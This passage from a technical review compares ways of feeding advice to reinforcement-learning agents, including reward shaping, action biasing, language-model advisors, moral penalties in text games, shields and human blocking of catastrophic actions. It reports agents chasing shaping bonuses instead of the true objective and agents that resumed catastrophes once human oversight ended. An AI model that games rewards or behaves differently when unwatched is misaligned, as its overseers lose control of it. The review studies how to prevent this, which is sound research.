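| Entropy-weighted advice | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Advice without the repeated runs | 94.0 | 72.3 |
| Control passing gradually from language model to agent | 74.9 | 0.1 |
| No advice | 5.9 | 0.0 |

These results are weak evidence about learning. The agent updated its policy only after every 50 episodes, and the entropy-weighted version failed once in 1,000 episodes on the small grid, so it succeeded in at least 49 of the first 50, before it had learned anything. The advisor could already do the task, and the scores don't show how well the agent would perform without the advisor.

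The comparison with gradual fading is also doubtful. An agent that starts under the full control of a nearly perfect advisor should succeed often in its early episodes, but this one succeeded in only one of 1,000 episodes on the larger grid. The two versions probably differed in more than the weighting rule. All runs used a single random seed, and the agent failed in one of the nine settings tried for the repeated runs, using all 50 steps on average.

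### Gates and triggers

A gate turns advice on or off according to a test. In *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better*, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, suggests actions for states that the agent has recently visited. The actor of a soft actor-critic agent then has an extra loss for failing to imitate the suggestion:

λ × g × (−log π(suggested action)).

The gate g is 0 if the critic already gives the suggested action the highest value, and 1 otherwise. For continuous actions, g is 0 if the suggestion is close enough to the actor's average action. Without the gate, imitation and the critic would both favour the same action, and the agent would stop exploring too soon.

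The gate therefore leaves the advice on whenever it conflicts with the learned values, the opposite of Sridharan's rule. In go/stay, let the critic have correct values of 10 and 9 while the advisor suggests staying, and ignore the small reward that soft actor-critic gives for unpredictability. If the actor stays with probability q, it maximises

10(1 − q) + 9q + λ log q,

which is highest when q = λ, or when q = 1 if λ is above 1. In general, q is λ divided by the action gap, up to a maximum of 1. The experiments used a λ of 10, so the agent would always stay unless the gap exceeded 10. Like β, λ is a weight in units of reward.

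The advice disappears only because a fixed schedule removes it, after 30,000 steps in most tasks. When the researchers varied λ in one drawer-opening task, a value of 50 gave the highest success rate and 100 gave noticeably worse results. Cutoffs of 20,000 and 40,000 steps made little difference. The researchers conclude that the method isn't very sensitive to either setting, though they tested only one task with one advisor.

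*LLaPipe* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets the weight of a language model's suggestions according to the agent's recent progress. The agent chooses a sequence of steps for preparing data, and its reward depends mainly on the accuracy of a model trained on the prepared data. The program fits a straight line to the accuracies from up to ten recent episodes. If the slope is below a threshold, the program mixes the agent's policy with the suggestions at a fixed weight. Otherwise the suggestions have a weight of zero.

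An agent that has found the best policy also has a flat learning curve, so a trigger with a threshold above zero calls the advisor again after the agent has finished learning. To limit the harm, Chang and colleagues have the program try the suggested sequences in order of the language model's stated confidence and stop at the first that beats the agent's best result so far. An overconfident suggestion therefore wastes an evaluation but can't be mistaken for an improvement. Over 50 episodes, the trigger reduced calls to the language model from 25 to 9. Average accuracy over 18 datasets was 82.0 per cent with the trigger, compared with 83.3 per cent for advice at fixed intervals and 79.1 per cent for Q-learning alone.

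Some methods rely on the advice becoming unimportant without a gate or a schedule. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *Memory-Based Advantage Shaping for LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, change the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average choice in the same state. They replace the advantage A with

A + ξU,

where U measures how closely the agent's behaviour matches successful plans in a memory, some of them from a language model. The weight ξ lies between 0 and 1. They argue that U matters early, when A is close to zero, and becomes negligible as the estimates of A improve.

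The argument does not account for how A changes by the end of learning. Once the agent follows the best policy, the action it takes has an advantage of zero again, so a constant ξU becomes larger relative to A. In go/stay, the advantage of staying is then −1. If ξU from the memory is higher for staying than for going by more than 1, the update pushes the agent away from the best policy. Nourzad and Joe-Wong say that their learning algorithm keeps its convergence guarantees, but this requires ξ or the differences in U to shrink, and they give no schedule for either.

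Their preliminary results are nevertheless encouraging. In a task with a locked door, the agent succeeded in 95 per cent of test episodes, compared with 97 per cent for a method that relies on continuous guidance from a language model. In a simpler navigation task, it learned faster than the comparison agents, but they eventually reached the same return.

### A confident advisor can be wrong

The rules differ most when an advisor repeats a mistake with full confidence. Suppose the go/stay agent already has correct values, but the advisor keeps recommending "stay" with a signal of 1. The table applies the formulas to this case.

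| Rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Action biasing, β starting at 2 and falling by 2 per cent per episode | stays for 35 episodes, then goes |
| Action biasing with the eligibility module, c = 2 | stays while training keeps the traces above 0.5, then goes |
| Advise, C = 0.8 | becomes more likely to stay with every label |
| Lazy PIES | drops the advice after trying each option once |
| Entropy-weighted advice, 99 per cent certain | goes on 9 per cent of turns, permanently |
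| Gated imitation, λ = 10 | stays until the cutoff, then learns to go |

The first row assumes that episodes have a time limit. Lazy PIES recovers fastest because it compares the returns from following the advice with the returns from ignoring it. The other rules rely on elapsed time, the amount of feedback or the advisor's certainty, none of which shows that the advice is wrong.

Comparing returns takes much more experience when the advice is nearly as good as the learner's policy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the learner's average return has settled 0.05 above the advisor's, and δ is 0.05. The bounds in Racing PIES then separate only after about 3,000 plays of each option. Until then, the agent follows the worse option half the time.

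Choosing by episode also treats the advisor as equally reliable everywhere. If an advisor is right in most rooms of a building and always wrong in one, the agent must follow it in all of them or in none. Satsangi and Behboudian suggest applying UCB PIES to each state and action separately. The agent could then ignore the advice in that one room, but it would have to visit each state often enough to judge the advice there.

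## Experiments that compare the methods directly

The formulas predict what an agent will do once its values are correct, but not how fast it will learn. To compare learning speed, researchers have to give several methods the same advice on the same task. Knox and Stone did this in 2010 with eight methods on mountain car.

### Eight methods on mountain car

The agent loses 1 point on each step until the car reaches the top of the hill, so an episode of 100 steps scores about −100. The advice came from two of 19 TAMER models that people had trained in advance, the best one and a typical one. Every agent learned by Sarsa(λ) for 500 episodes, and Knox and Stone averaged at least 30 runs. Where a method needed a weight or another setting, they tried four to six values, all powers of ten, and reported the best.

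| Method | Where the advice H enters | Does its weight fade? | Total reward over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action biasing | choice of action | yes | highest with both models |
| Control sharing | choice of action | yes | second highest |
| Reward shaping | reward | yes | higher than Sarsa(λ) alone |
| Q augmentation | choice and update | no | higher than Sarsa(λ) alone |
| Imitation at the start | Q begins as a scaled copy of H | no weight | no consistent gain |
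| Potential from H | reward, as a difference of potentials | no | little effect |
| Extra action | a new action, "do what H prefers" | no | higher with the best model, much lower with the typical one |
| Extra input | H joins the inputs to Q | no | lower than Sarsa(λ) alone |

Only action biasing and control sharing earned more reward over the whole run than the best TAMER model did when it chose every action.

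The advice also improved the agents' final policies. A weight that fades by 2 per cent per episode falls to 0.03 per cent of its starting value by the 400th episode, so in the last 100 episodes these agents chose actions mostly by their own values. Almost all the methods that outperformed plain Sarsa(λ) at the end of training still did so when Knox and Stone gave the plain agent 1,000 episodes, though they ran that check only ten times.

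Some methods may have failed because of how these agents compute Q, which is a weighted sum of inputs. Most inputs describe one small part of the task, so correcting the weight on one changes the values only in that part. H has a value for every state and action, so correcting its weight changes every estimate at once. Knox and Stone also suspect that tuning the learner's settings for the original version hurt the methods that altered Q's inputs or starting weights.

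The potential-based method set each state's potential to the highest H in that state. Its weak effect suggests that the trainers' feedback contained information about which action was better in a state, but little about which states were better. The trainers may also have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about states.

Advice helped more when the agents started with low value estimates. All returns in this task are negative, so a starting value of 0 is too high for every action. If an advised action is worth −60 and one update moves its estimate halfway there, the estimate falls from 0 to −30. The untried actions, still at 0, now look better, so the agent turns away from the advised action. If the estimates start at −120, the same update raises the advised action to −90, above the untried actions. The results in the table are for this low start. Knox and Stone compared them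 with plain Sarsa(λ) at the high start, because plain Sarsa(λ) earned more there than at the low start.

The methods in the table also differ both in their updates and in whether the weight on the advice fades. The three methods with fading weights did well, and the four weakest had no fading weight. Q augmentation has a different update from action biasing and a constant weight, so either could explain its lower score. Reward shaping and action biasing are easier to compare because they used the same advice and the same rate of fading.

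### The best four on cart-pole

*Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011) tested the four most successful methods on a second task, cart-pole, in which the agent earns a reward of 1 for every step that the pole stays close enough to vertical. One of the researchers trained the advice model, and each run lasted 150 episodes. The paper also repeated the earlier mountain car test with at least 40 runs. Knox and Stone published a fuller version of the paper in 2012.

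They counted a method as fully successful if it beat both plain Sarsa(λ) and the TAMER model acting alone, in total reward and in reward at the end of the run. Action biasing and control sharing met this standard on both tasks. Action biasing had earned significantly more reward than control sharing in 2010, but this time neither was clearly better. Q augmentation met the standard on cart-pole, though it did significantly worse than action biasing and control sharing. On mountain car, Q augmentation and reward shaping met every part of the standard except beating the TAMER models in total reward. On cart-pole, reward shaping did not significantly change the agent's performance on either measure, even at its best weight.

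A weight near zero turns any of these methods into plain Sarsa(λ), so if the researchers try a wide enough range of weights and keep the best one, a method can hardly finish far below the plain agent. The finding of "no significant change" for reward shaping is then close to the worst possible result. Because the best weight is chosen afterwards, the results also don't reflect the effort of finding it.

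Knox and Stone looked at how the results changed with the weight β. They considered how badly each method did at its worst weight, how wide its range of helpful weights was, and whether the same weights helped on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping.

The size of the rewards may partly explain the results on mountain car. The highest useful weight for action biasing was around 100. If reward shaping used that weight, a step with an H of 1 would earn 99 instead of −1, and the agent could gain more by collecting approval than by reaching the top. In action biasing, the same weight only makes the agent copy its trainer until the weight fades.

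This reason does not fit cart-pole as well, because an agent that keeps earning approval there also keeps the pole up. Knox and Stone give a more general explanation. Researchers usually add a bonus to the reward to guide exploration, but the bonus does so only "indirectly through precariously tampering with the reward signal". The agent has to take the approved action, receive the bonus and raise the action's value before the advice affects its choices. Action biasing and control sharing guide the agent's next choice directly.

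They conclude that a method does better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the update. Q augmentation affects both and ranked in the middle. They also point out that, under certain conditions, it is equivalent to look-ahead advice, the potential-based method that adds the potential back when the agent chooses an action. So even a form of shaping that preserves the best policy was less effective here than methods that leave the update alone. This part of the evidence still has the flaw from 2010, because Q augmentation was again the only method whose weight did not fade.

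The advice in these tests also suited action biasing. People had judged whole actions, and the models built from their judgments were good enough to speed up learning. The experiments did not include a misleading trainer. They also did not include advice written as a difference of potentials, which can lead action biasing to favor the wrong actions.

Knox and Stone's later test, in which a trainer could step in during learning, included only action biasing and control sharing. Both methods use advice to choose actions, so the test cannot show whether this works better than adding advice to the reward. Each condition had three runs because each run needed its own training session, which took about 8 minutes on mountain car and 15 on cart-pole. A finished TAMER model, by contrast, can be reused for any number of runs.

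### Advise against three older methods

Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing and reward shaping in 2013. All four used Bayesian Q-learning. The test games were Pac-Man, on a 5 by 5 board with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger, on a 4 by 4 board with two cars and two water hazards. The agent gained 500 points for a win, lost 500 for a loss and lost 1 for each step. A program gave the labels, using a list of best actions that a person had prepared.

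The experiments varied how often the program labelled an action (L) and how often its labels were right (C). The scores cover 300 episodes. A score of 0 means the agent did as well as it would have without advice, a negative score means it did worse, and a score of 1 would mean it earned the highest possible reward.

| Feedback | Game | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping | Advise |
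|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Pac-Man | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Ideal | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Reduced consistency | Pac-Man | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 | −0.01 |
| Reduced consistency | Frogger | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Reduced frequency | Pac-Man | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Reduced frequency | Frogger | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Moderate | Pac-Man | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
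| Moderate | Frogger | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Ideal feedback had L and C both at 1.0, and moderate feedback had L at 0.5 and C at 0.8. In the text and learning curves, reduced frequency has L = 0.1 and C = 1.0, and reduced consistency has L = 1.0 and C = 0.55, as the names imply. The headings in the published table swap these two pairs of values.

The scores suggest that the names are right and that the numbers in the headings were swapped. The text cites the column containing −2.87 as its most extreme example of reduced consistency. Advise's results also fit this reading, since it gained almost nothing in the condition named "reduced consistency" and clearly gained in the one named "reduced frequency". A label that is right 55 per cent of the time carries at most 0.007 bits of information, while a label that is always right can carry 1 bit, so one perfect label for every ten actions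 gives the agent up to 14 times as much information as a 55 per cent label for every action.

Advise had the highest score in six of the eight cases, but the comparison favoured it outside the ideal condition. Griffith and colleagues gave Advise the true value of C in every case, but tuned the other methods by hand on ideal feedback and kept those settings in the other conditions. They argue that knowing C would not have told them how to set the other methods' parameters, and acknowledge that different settings might have produced better results. The ideal condition is therefore the fairest test, and Advise led there in both games. The program's errors were also random, as Advise assumes, so none of the eight cases involves an advisor who keeps repeating one mistake.

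In the moderate Pac-Man case, both action biasing and reward shaping beat Advise. Griffith and colleagues attribute part of action biasing's lead to the excessive weight it gave the labels. With half of the actions labelled, that weight pushed the agent towards the goal without trapping it in loops. This agrees with their separate finding that Advise learned faster when it overestimated C. Weighting the labels by their true accuracy correctly measures the evidence they provide, but a higher weight can still produce faster learning over 300 episodes.

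### Why control sharing fell so far

Control sharing did about as well as action biasing in Knox and Stone's second comparison, but it had the lowest score in every row of Griffith and colleagues' table. The difference probably comes from how the two groups set the probability of following the advisor.

Knox and Stone steadily reduced the advisor's influence after each episode. Under Griffith and colleagues' rule, each label takes 1,000 steps to wear off, so five labels in quick succession give the advisor full control for about 4,000 steps. A program that labels every action therefore controls the agent almost constantly, even when its labels are right only 55 per cent of the time, which is little better than chance.

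Griffith and colleagues also point out that control sharing cannot use both sources of information in the same decision, a weakness that better settings would not remove. Suppose the labels rule out the second of three actions, and the agent's own experience rules out the first. Advise and action biasing can both combine this evidence to find the third action. A control-sharing agent chooses between the first and third actions when it follows the labels, and between the second and third when it follows its own experience, so it is wrong half the time if it breaks ties at random.

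Griffith and colleagues themselves call reward shaping's scores misleading. In Frogger, rare or wrong labels could cause endless loops, so they had to use a bonus of only 1 point, which partly explains the method's small effects there. In Pac-Man they could use 100 points because the agent looped between two neighbouring squares only until the ghost came near and drove it away. With the same bonus, the method could have failed on a board without a ghost.

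### Penalties, removed actions and action guidance

When the advice is certain to be right, a designer can remove bad actions altogether. In 2020, Shengyi Huang and Santiago Ontañón compared this with penalties in μRTS, a small real-time strategy game. The game's rules make most commands invalid at any given time, such as an order to move a unit from an empty square. They penalized some agents for each invalid command, and for other agents they set the probability of every invalid command to zero. Removing the commands worked on every map size they tried, while penalties worked only on the smallest map, which has far fewer invalid commands.

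The number of possible commands matters. If only 10 of 1,000 commands are valid, an untrained agent that chooses at random wastes 99 per cent of its turns. From each penalty it learns about one command in one situation, and it has to generalise from there. An agent given a list of permitted actions, called a mask, never wastes a turn on an invalid command. But the mask here follows the rules of a game, which are never wrong, so the comparison does not show what happens when a designer removes a good action by mistake.

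Huang and Ontañón also developed action guidance, which uses advice written as a reward bonus to influence an agent's choice of actions. An auxiliary agent learns from a reward with the bonuses added. The main agent learns only from the game's own sparse reward, but it often follows the auxiliary agent at first, and less often as training goes on. This is a form of control sharing in which the advisor is an agent trained on the shaped reward.

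They found that an agent trained directly on the bonuses sometimes pursued them instead of the true objective. The main agent kept most of the gain in speed and still learned to pursue the true objective. In go/stay, a bonus of 2 for staying would teach the auxiliary agent to stay forever. The main agent would copy it for a time, but its own values would not include the bonus, so it could learn to go as the auxiliary agent's influence faded.

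### One teacher and four forms of advice

More recently, Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah (2025), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, gave the same advice through both channels to neural-network agents learning to defend a simulated computer network. The agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method with a critic. The advisor was another PPO agent that had already trained for 100 episodes, so it was useful at first but possible to surpass. They averaged the results for each of four forms of advice over ten runs of 500 episodes.

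- Reward shaping added 2.5 to the reward when the agent took the recommended action, and 1 when it took another action on the recommended computer.
- Masking multiplied the probability of every other action by a number that started at 0 and rose to 1.
- An auxiliary loss trained the policy to give the recommended action a higher probability, whatever the agent had done.
- The last form gave the agent the recommendation as an extra input.

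Reward shaping made no noticeable difference, whether the bonus faded or stopped suddenly at episode 40. With the mask on, agents began with rewards of about 50, which fell to about 40 as the mask faded and then recovered. With the auxiliary loss, agents started poorly but matched their teacher by about episode 20, whereas an agent without advice took until about episode 110. The unadvised agent had caught up with these agents by about episode 180, so the auxiliary loss sped up learning but did not improve the final policy.

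Giving the agent advice as an extra input failed for Tholl and colleagues, as it had for Knox and Stone fifteen years earlier. Each possible recommendation had its own input, and by episode 500 the active input had become one of the strongest influences on the agent's choice in the state they examined. But the recommended action was not among the agent's four most likely actions, so the agent had not learned which action the input recommended.

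The contrast between the bonus and the auxiliary loss fits Knox and Stone's point about delay. If there were 100 actions, an untrained agent would take the recommended one about once in 100 turns, and it would receive the full bonus only on those turns. The auxiliary loss moves the policy towards the recommendation on every turn. However, Tholl and colleagues report only one size of bonus, so a larger or longer-lasting one might have done better.

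The drop after masking probably occurs because the policy learns little from choices that the advisor makes for it. Ma and colleagues avoided policy-gradient methods in GuidedSAC for the same reason. The auxiliary loss is the usual remedy.

### Language models as advisors

The 2025 experiments with language-model advisors compare ways of guiding the agent's choices, but they do not test the same advice as an addition to the reward. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*. They returned to the cyber-defence task and compared three combinations of the earlier methods: extra input with reward shaping, extra input with masking, and masking with the auxiliary loss. The advisor in this comparison was a trained PPO agent, because a language model needed too much computing power. They then tested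 only the best combination, masking with the auxiliary loss, with a language model. That combination's advantage over the others may not hold for an advisor that makes different mistakes.

The language model had eight billion parameters and extra training on cybersecurity. It was the best of four candidates, but it scored only 45.5 out of 100 on questions about which action to take. Even so, the advised agent started with an average reward of about 55, compared with about 25 without advice.

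The form of the advice mattered after the advisor stopped giving it. At first the language model named a single action. After 80 episodes of learning only from this advice, the agent gave its most likely action a probability of 99.96 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for an agent that had trained alone for 10,000 episodes. At 99.96 per cent, an agent tries another action about once in 2,500 turns, so it learns very little about the alternatives.

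Tholl and colleagues then converted the language model's output into probabilities for all actions. After the advisor withdrew at episode 64, agents trained this way averaged about 68, compared with about 59 for those given single recommendations. The unadvised agent reached the same level at about episode 4,800.

In *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on mathematics problems, with a reward that depended on whether the answer was correct. Their method, MENTOR, mixes the learner's probabilities for each token with those of a stronger expert model, giving the expert more weight when the learner is more uncertain. Bhatta and colleagues instead based the weight on the advisor's uncertainty, measured by entropy.

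MENTOR calculates the expert's weight by dividing the entropy of the learner's probabilities by a threshold and capping the result at 1. The threshold is a fixed percentile of the entropies in the current batch, so if the learner becomes more certain and every entropy halves, the threshold halves too and the weights stay the same. Because the expert's weight does not fade automatically, MENTOR also reduces the influence of guided solutions on a schedule.

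The task's reward limits the damage from bad guidance. A guided solution affects training only if it scores above the average of the learner's own attempts at that problem, so the learner never imitates guidance that leads to a wrong answer. If the learner solves a problem in one attempt out of four, a correct guided solution counts as 0.75 above average, before weighting, and an incorrect one counts as zero.

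Jiang and colleagues compared MENTOR with two other ways of using an expert. LUFFY adds complete expert solutions to the learner's own attempts, and QuestA gives the learner the first half of an expert solution as a hint. The table shows average scores over nine tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

| Learner | No expert | Complete solutions | First half as a hint | Mixing by uncertainty |
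|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 20.6 | 21.5 | 19.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 31.0 | 31.1 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 42.8 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

These are single scores without error bars, so the smallest differences mean little. MENTOR's lead is larger, at least 2.3 points over the next-best method for every learner. Jiang and colleagues think that complete solutions led the learner to copy the expert's style along with its reasoning. The learner picked up filler words such as "okay" and "wait", while the model trained with MENTOR used these less and used "verify" and "check" more.

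The hints helped the strongest learner most and made the weakest one worse. Jiang and colleagues explain that a weak model struggles to finish a solution once the hint ends.

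## Advice meant to override the environment's reward

The methods described so far treat the environment's reward as correct and the advice as fallible help. But a reward can leave out something that matters, such as harm to others. For example, a game may give points for a theft without deducting any for the harm to the victim. Advice against the theft then has to change the agent's final behaviour, so a method that guarantees the best policy stays the same is unsuitable.

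Suppose an agent can take a job, which gives a reward of 6 and ends the task, or enter a shop, which gives no immediate reward. In the shop it can steal for a reward of 10 or leave with nothing, and either choice ends the task. With a discount factor of 0.9, entering the shop and stealing is worth 9, so the best policy under the environment's reward is to steal, but the designers want the agent to take the job.

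Potential-based shaping can't prevent the thefts, because it keeps the actions in every state in the same order. Advice that fades, as in PIES, only postpones them. The designers need advice that stays in force and is strong enough to prevent them. A penalty in the reward must be above 3.33, because 0.9 × (10 − 3.33) = 6. A penalty that applies only when the agent chooses must be above 10, because the alternative inside the shop is worth 0.

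A Q-learning agent doesn't take the job even with a choice penalty of 20. It still values stealing at 10 and entering the shop at 9, so it enters, doesn't steal and leaves with nothing. A Sarsa agent accounts for the penalty's effect on its next choice, so it learns that entering is worth 0 and takes the job.

### Moral judgements in 25 text games

In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues tested both policy shaping and adding advice to the reward on games whose rewards ignore morality. They used 25 text adventures by the 1980s games company Infocom, in which the player reads a description and types a command. Over six months, students read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelled morally significant events. They rated the severity of each harmful act from 1 to 3, with trespassing at 1, theft at 2 and murder at 3. In walkthroughs by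 expert players, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned reward were immoral by these labels.

The agent, called CALM, uses a language model to propose commands, learns their values by Q-learning and chooses among them by softmax. For the advice, Hendrycks and colleagues used a second language model that had learned to predict everyday moral judgements. It reads the command as a sentence beginning with "I" and scores how immoral it is. If the score is above a threshold, the agent uses

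Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − 10.

This is the action-biasing formula with β = 10, and with H = −1 for commands above the threshold and 0 for all others. Under softmax, subtracting 10 divides a command's odds by about 22,000, so the rule is close to a ban, and it does not weaken over time.

For comparison, they put the same judgements in the reward, as a penalty of 0.5 for each immoral action. They also replaced the model with the games' true labels in both versions. The table gives the summed degrees of harm to others per episode and the share of the available score the agent earned.

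| Advice | Harm per episode | Score, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68 |
| Model's judgement, in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68 |
| Model's judgement, at the choice | 1.90 | 3.64 |
| True labels, in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64 |
| True labels, at the choice | 0.13 | 3.52 |

The model's advice at the moment of choice reduced harm by 39 per cent, and harm fell in 22 of the 25 games. (The paper's text gives 64 per cent and 23 games, but its tables contradict those figures.) The agent also did less harm throughout training.

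Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the near-disappearance of harm under the true labels to the size of the penalty. The remaining harm came from situations in which the agent had no harmless option. The comparison between policy shaping and reward penalties is weaker because the policy-shaping penalty was much larger. If a harmful action leads to no further rewards or penalties, a reward penalty of 0.5 lowers its learned value by 0.5, which reduces its odds of being chosen to 61 per cent of what they were. Hendrycks and colleagues tested only one strength of each method, so the results show only that a penalty large enough to rule out most harmful actions prevents more harm than a small one. A larger reward penalty might have prevented as much harm as policy shaping did.

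They also point out an advantage of putting advice in the reward. A reward arrives after the action, when its consequences are visible, and some actions look harmless until then. For example, it's impossible to tell from the command "pull the lever" what the lever does. Their own reward version didn't use this advantage, since it relied on the same model and threshold.

The agent did worse without the threshold. When it subtracted ten times the model's raw score instead, harm rose to 2.42 and the agent's own score fell to 3.08 per cent. The raw score differs between actions that should be treated the same. If two harmless commands score 0.1 and 0.2, the weighted difference is 1, which makes the agent 2.7 times as likely to choose the first.

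The advice reduced the agents' reward very little, but the agents played poorly, earning less than 4 per cent of the available score. The expert walkthroughs earned all of it and accumulated 14.12 points of harm. The walkthroughs include few unnecessary immoral acts, so most of that harm was probably needed to finish the games. The agents seldom got far enough to face this conflict between scoring points and avoiding harm.

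### Steering a trained agent in MACHIAVELLI

MACHIAVELLI is a later collection of 134 text games with labels for ethical violations, power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used it to test advice given only after training. They trained an agent to score points in each of ten games. They then trained a classifier for each kind of behaviour, such as deception or killing, on other games in the collection.

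At each turn, the classifier scores the available actions, and a softmax over the reversed scores gives the least suspect actions the highest probabilities. If the designer wants to avoid several kinds of behaviour, the program averages their probabilities. The final policy is

π = (1 − w) π_agent + w π_classifier,

where w is the classifier's weight. Mujtaba and colleagues credit this approach to Griffith and colleagues, but Advise multiplies the two policies. Averaging them is equivalent to control sharing, because the agent follows the classifier's policy on a share w of its turns. A harmful action that the trained policy favours can therefore stay likely even if the classifier almost rules it out.

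The next table gives points as a percentage of those available. For the other two measures, an agent that acts at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| The same, w = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 103 |
| The same, w = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| The same, w = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Harm penalty during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |

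The table supports a narrower claim than Mujtaba and colleagues' conclusion that their method outperforms training-time shaping. They emphasise the fall of 62 in violations at w = 0.5, but at that weight the agent is close to random play on all three measures. At w = 0.2, it commits about as many violations as the agent trained with the penalty but earns 8.5 fewer points. Adding the classifier to the agent trained with the penalty, also at w = 0.2, cut its points from 27.7 to 18.3 and its violations only from 106 to 104.

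The mixing rule probably explains much of the lost score. On its share of the turns, the classifier's policy chooses actions without regard to points, even when no option is harmful. The training-time method, much like the rule in Jiminy Cricket, subtracts a penalty only from the values of actions that a harm model flags. Its agent also learns with the penalty in place, so it can find routes that earn points without the flagged actions. An agent that receives the advice only after training may keep following the routes it has already learned. The two methods differ in both timing and rule, so comparing them can't show how much each contributes.

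The classifiers did better against the single harm each one targeted. With the deception classifier at w = 0.5, deception fell from 142 to 79, compared with 98 for the training-time method. With the killing classifier at w = 1, killing fell from 162 to 50, compared with 102 for the training-time method. The totals in the table fell less because they average over steered agents that each avoided only one kind of behaviour. Avoiding one harm can also increase another. Killing and deception tended to move in opposite directions, probably because lying is often the alternative to murder in the games.

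These figures come from ten games with very different scores. The unsteered agent's deception score of 142 has a standard deviation of 139 across games. The classifiers also raised many false alarms. The killing classifier recognised 94 per cent of killings, but its reported scores imply that only about one in nine of the actions it flagged was a killing.

### Blocking by a person or a formal rule

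A supervisor can also forbid an action, which has the same effect as a prior of zero. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) derive the ban from a formal rule. The designer writes the rule in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must always or never happen, and supplies a rough model of how the environment can change. A program then finds every state from which the agent can obey the rule whatever the environment does. The resulting shield forbids any action that might lead out of those states and allows all other actions.

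One of their examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Once the agent opens the valve, it has to leave it open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres may flow in each second. The shield therefore prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, however large the reward for a full tank. This guarantee depends on the model being accurate, so a valve that let in 3 litres a second could still cause an overflow.

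Shields are still in use. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that automatically builds the formal model of a small grid world. In one task, the agent must reach a goal on slippery ground without sliding into lava, and the designer sets the shield's risk threshold.

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) blocks actions without access to the agent's program. It proves a guarantee for an advisor whose estimate of every optimal action value is within e of the truth. If the advisor forbids each action whose estimated value is more than 2e below the highest estimate, it never forbids the best action, and every action it allows is at most 4e worse than the best. But these values are measured under the environment's reward. In the shop, stealing is the best action under that reward, so the rule would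 never forbid it. To forbid stealing, the advisor has to judge actions by a different standard, and the guarantee then no longer applies to the environment's reward.

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had people decide which actions to block in three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame and replaced any action that was about to cause a "catastrophe". In Pong, a catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which the game itself doesn't punish. The program also penalized the agent for each blocked attempt. A neural network then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking permanently.

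The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders with blocking, compared with more than 10,000 in each game without any oversight. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant dying on the first level, blocking reduced deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that received the penalty but were free to act once the person stopped watching. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so a catastrophe was never worthwhile. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them entirely. They also earned less reward than the blocked agents.

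### Whether to penalise a blocked action

After a supervisor replaces an agent's action, the program must determine what the agent learns about the action it attempted. Abel and colleagues leave the agent where it was and give it a large negative reward, as if it had carried out the action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe this option and a second one, in which the program gives the attempted action the reward that the safe replacement earned. Under the second option, the agent may keep attempting the unsafe action forever, which does no harm while the shield is in place.

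The next table compares these options in the shop with a penalty of 20, for a Q-learning agent with a learning rate of 0.5. The agent in the first row learned its values before the advice began, and the others learned theirs while receiving the advice. The last column shows how many thefts the agent must commit after the advice ends before its learned value for stealing exceeds 6.67, the point above which the shop is worth more than the job.

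| Arrangement | Learned value of stealing | Behaviour with the advice | Thefts to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty at the choice only | 10 | enters the shop, leaves with nothing | 0 |
| Penalty in the reward, no block | −10 | takes the job | 3 |
| Block, with the reward for leaving | 0 | takes the job | 2 |
| Block and penalty | −20 | takes the job | 4 |

The penalty is unnecessary while the block stays in place. If the program credits stealing with the result of leaving, the agent learns that the shop is worth nothing. If the block later fails or ends, the penalty adds only a small margin of safety, because the agent needs only a few exploratory thefts to learn the reward for stealing.

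The experiments don't settle the question, because Saunders and colleagues always combined the block with a penalty. Abel and colleagues did the same in a simplified version of Pong, where a program stopped the paddle from exceeding a speed limit. Their blocked agent learned without visible side effects. An agent free to break the limit had learned to avoid high speeds by the end, but its total return over the run was about five times worse.

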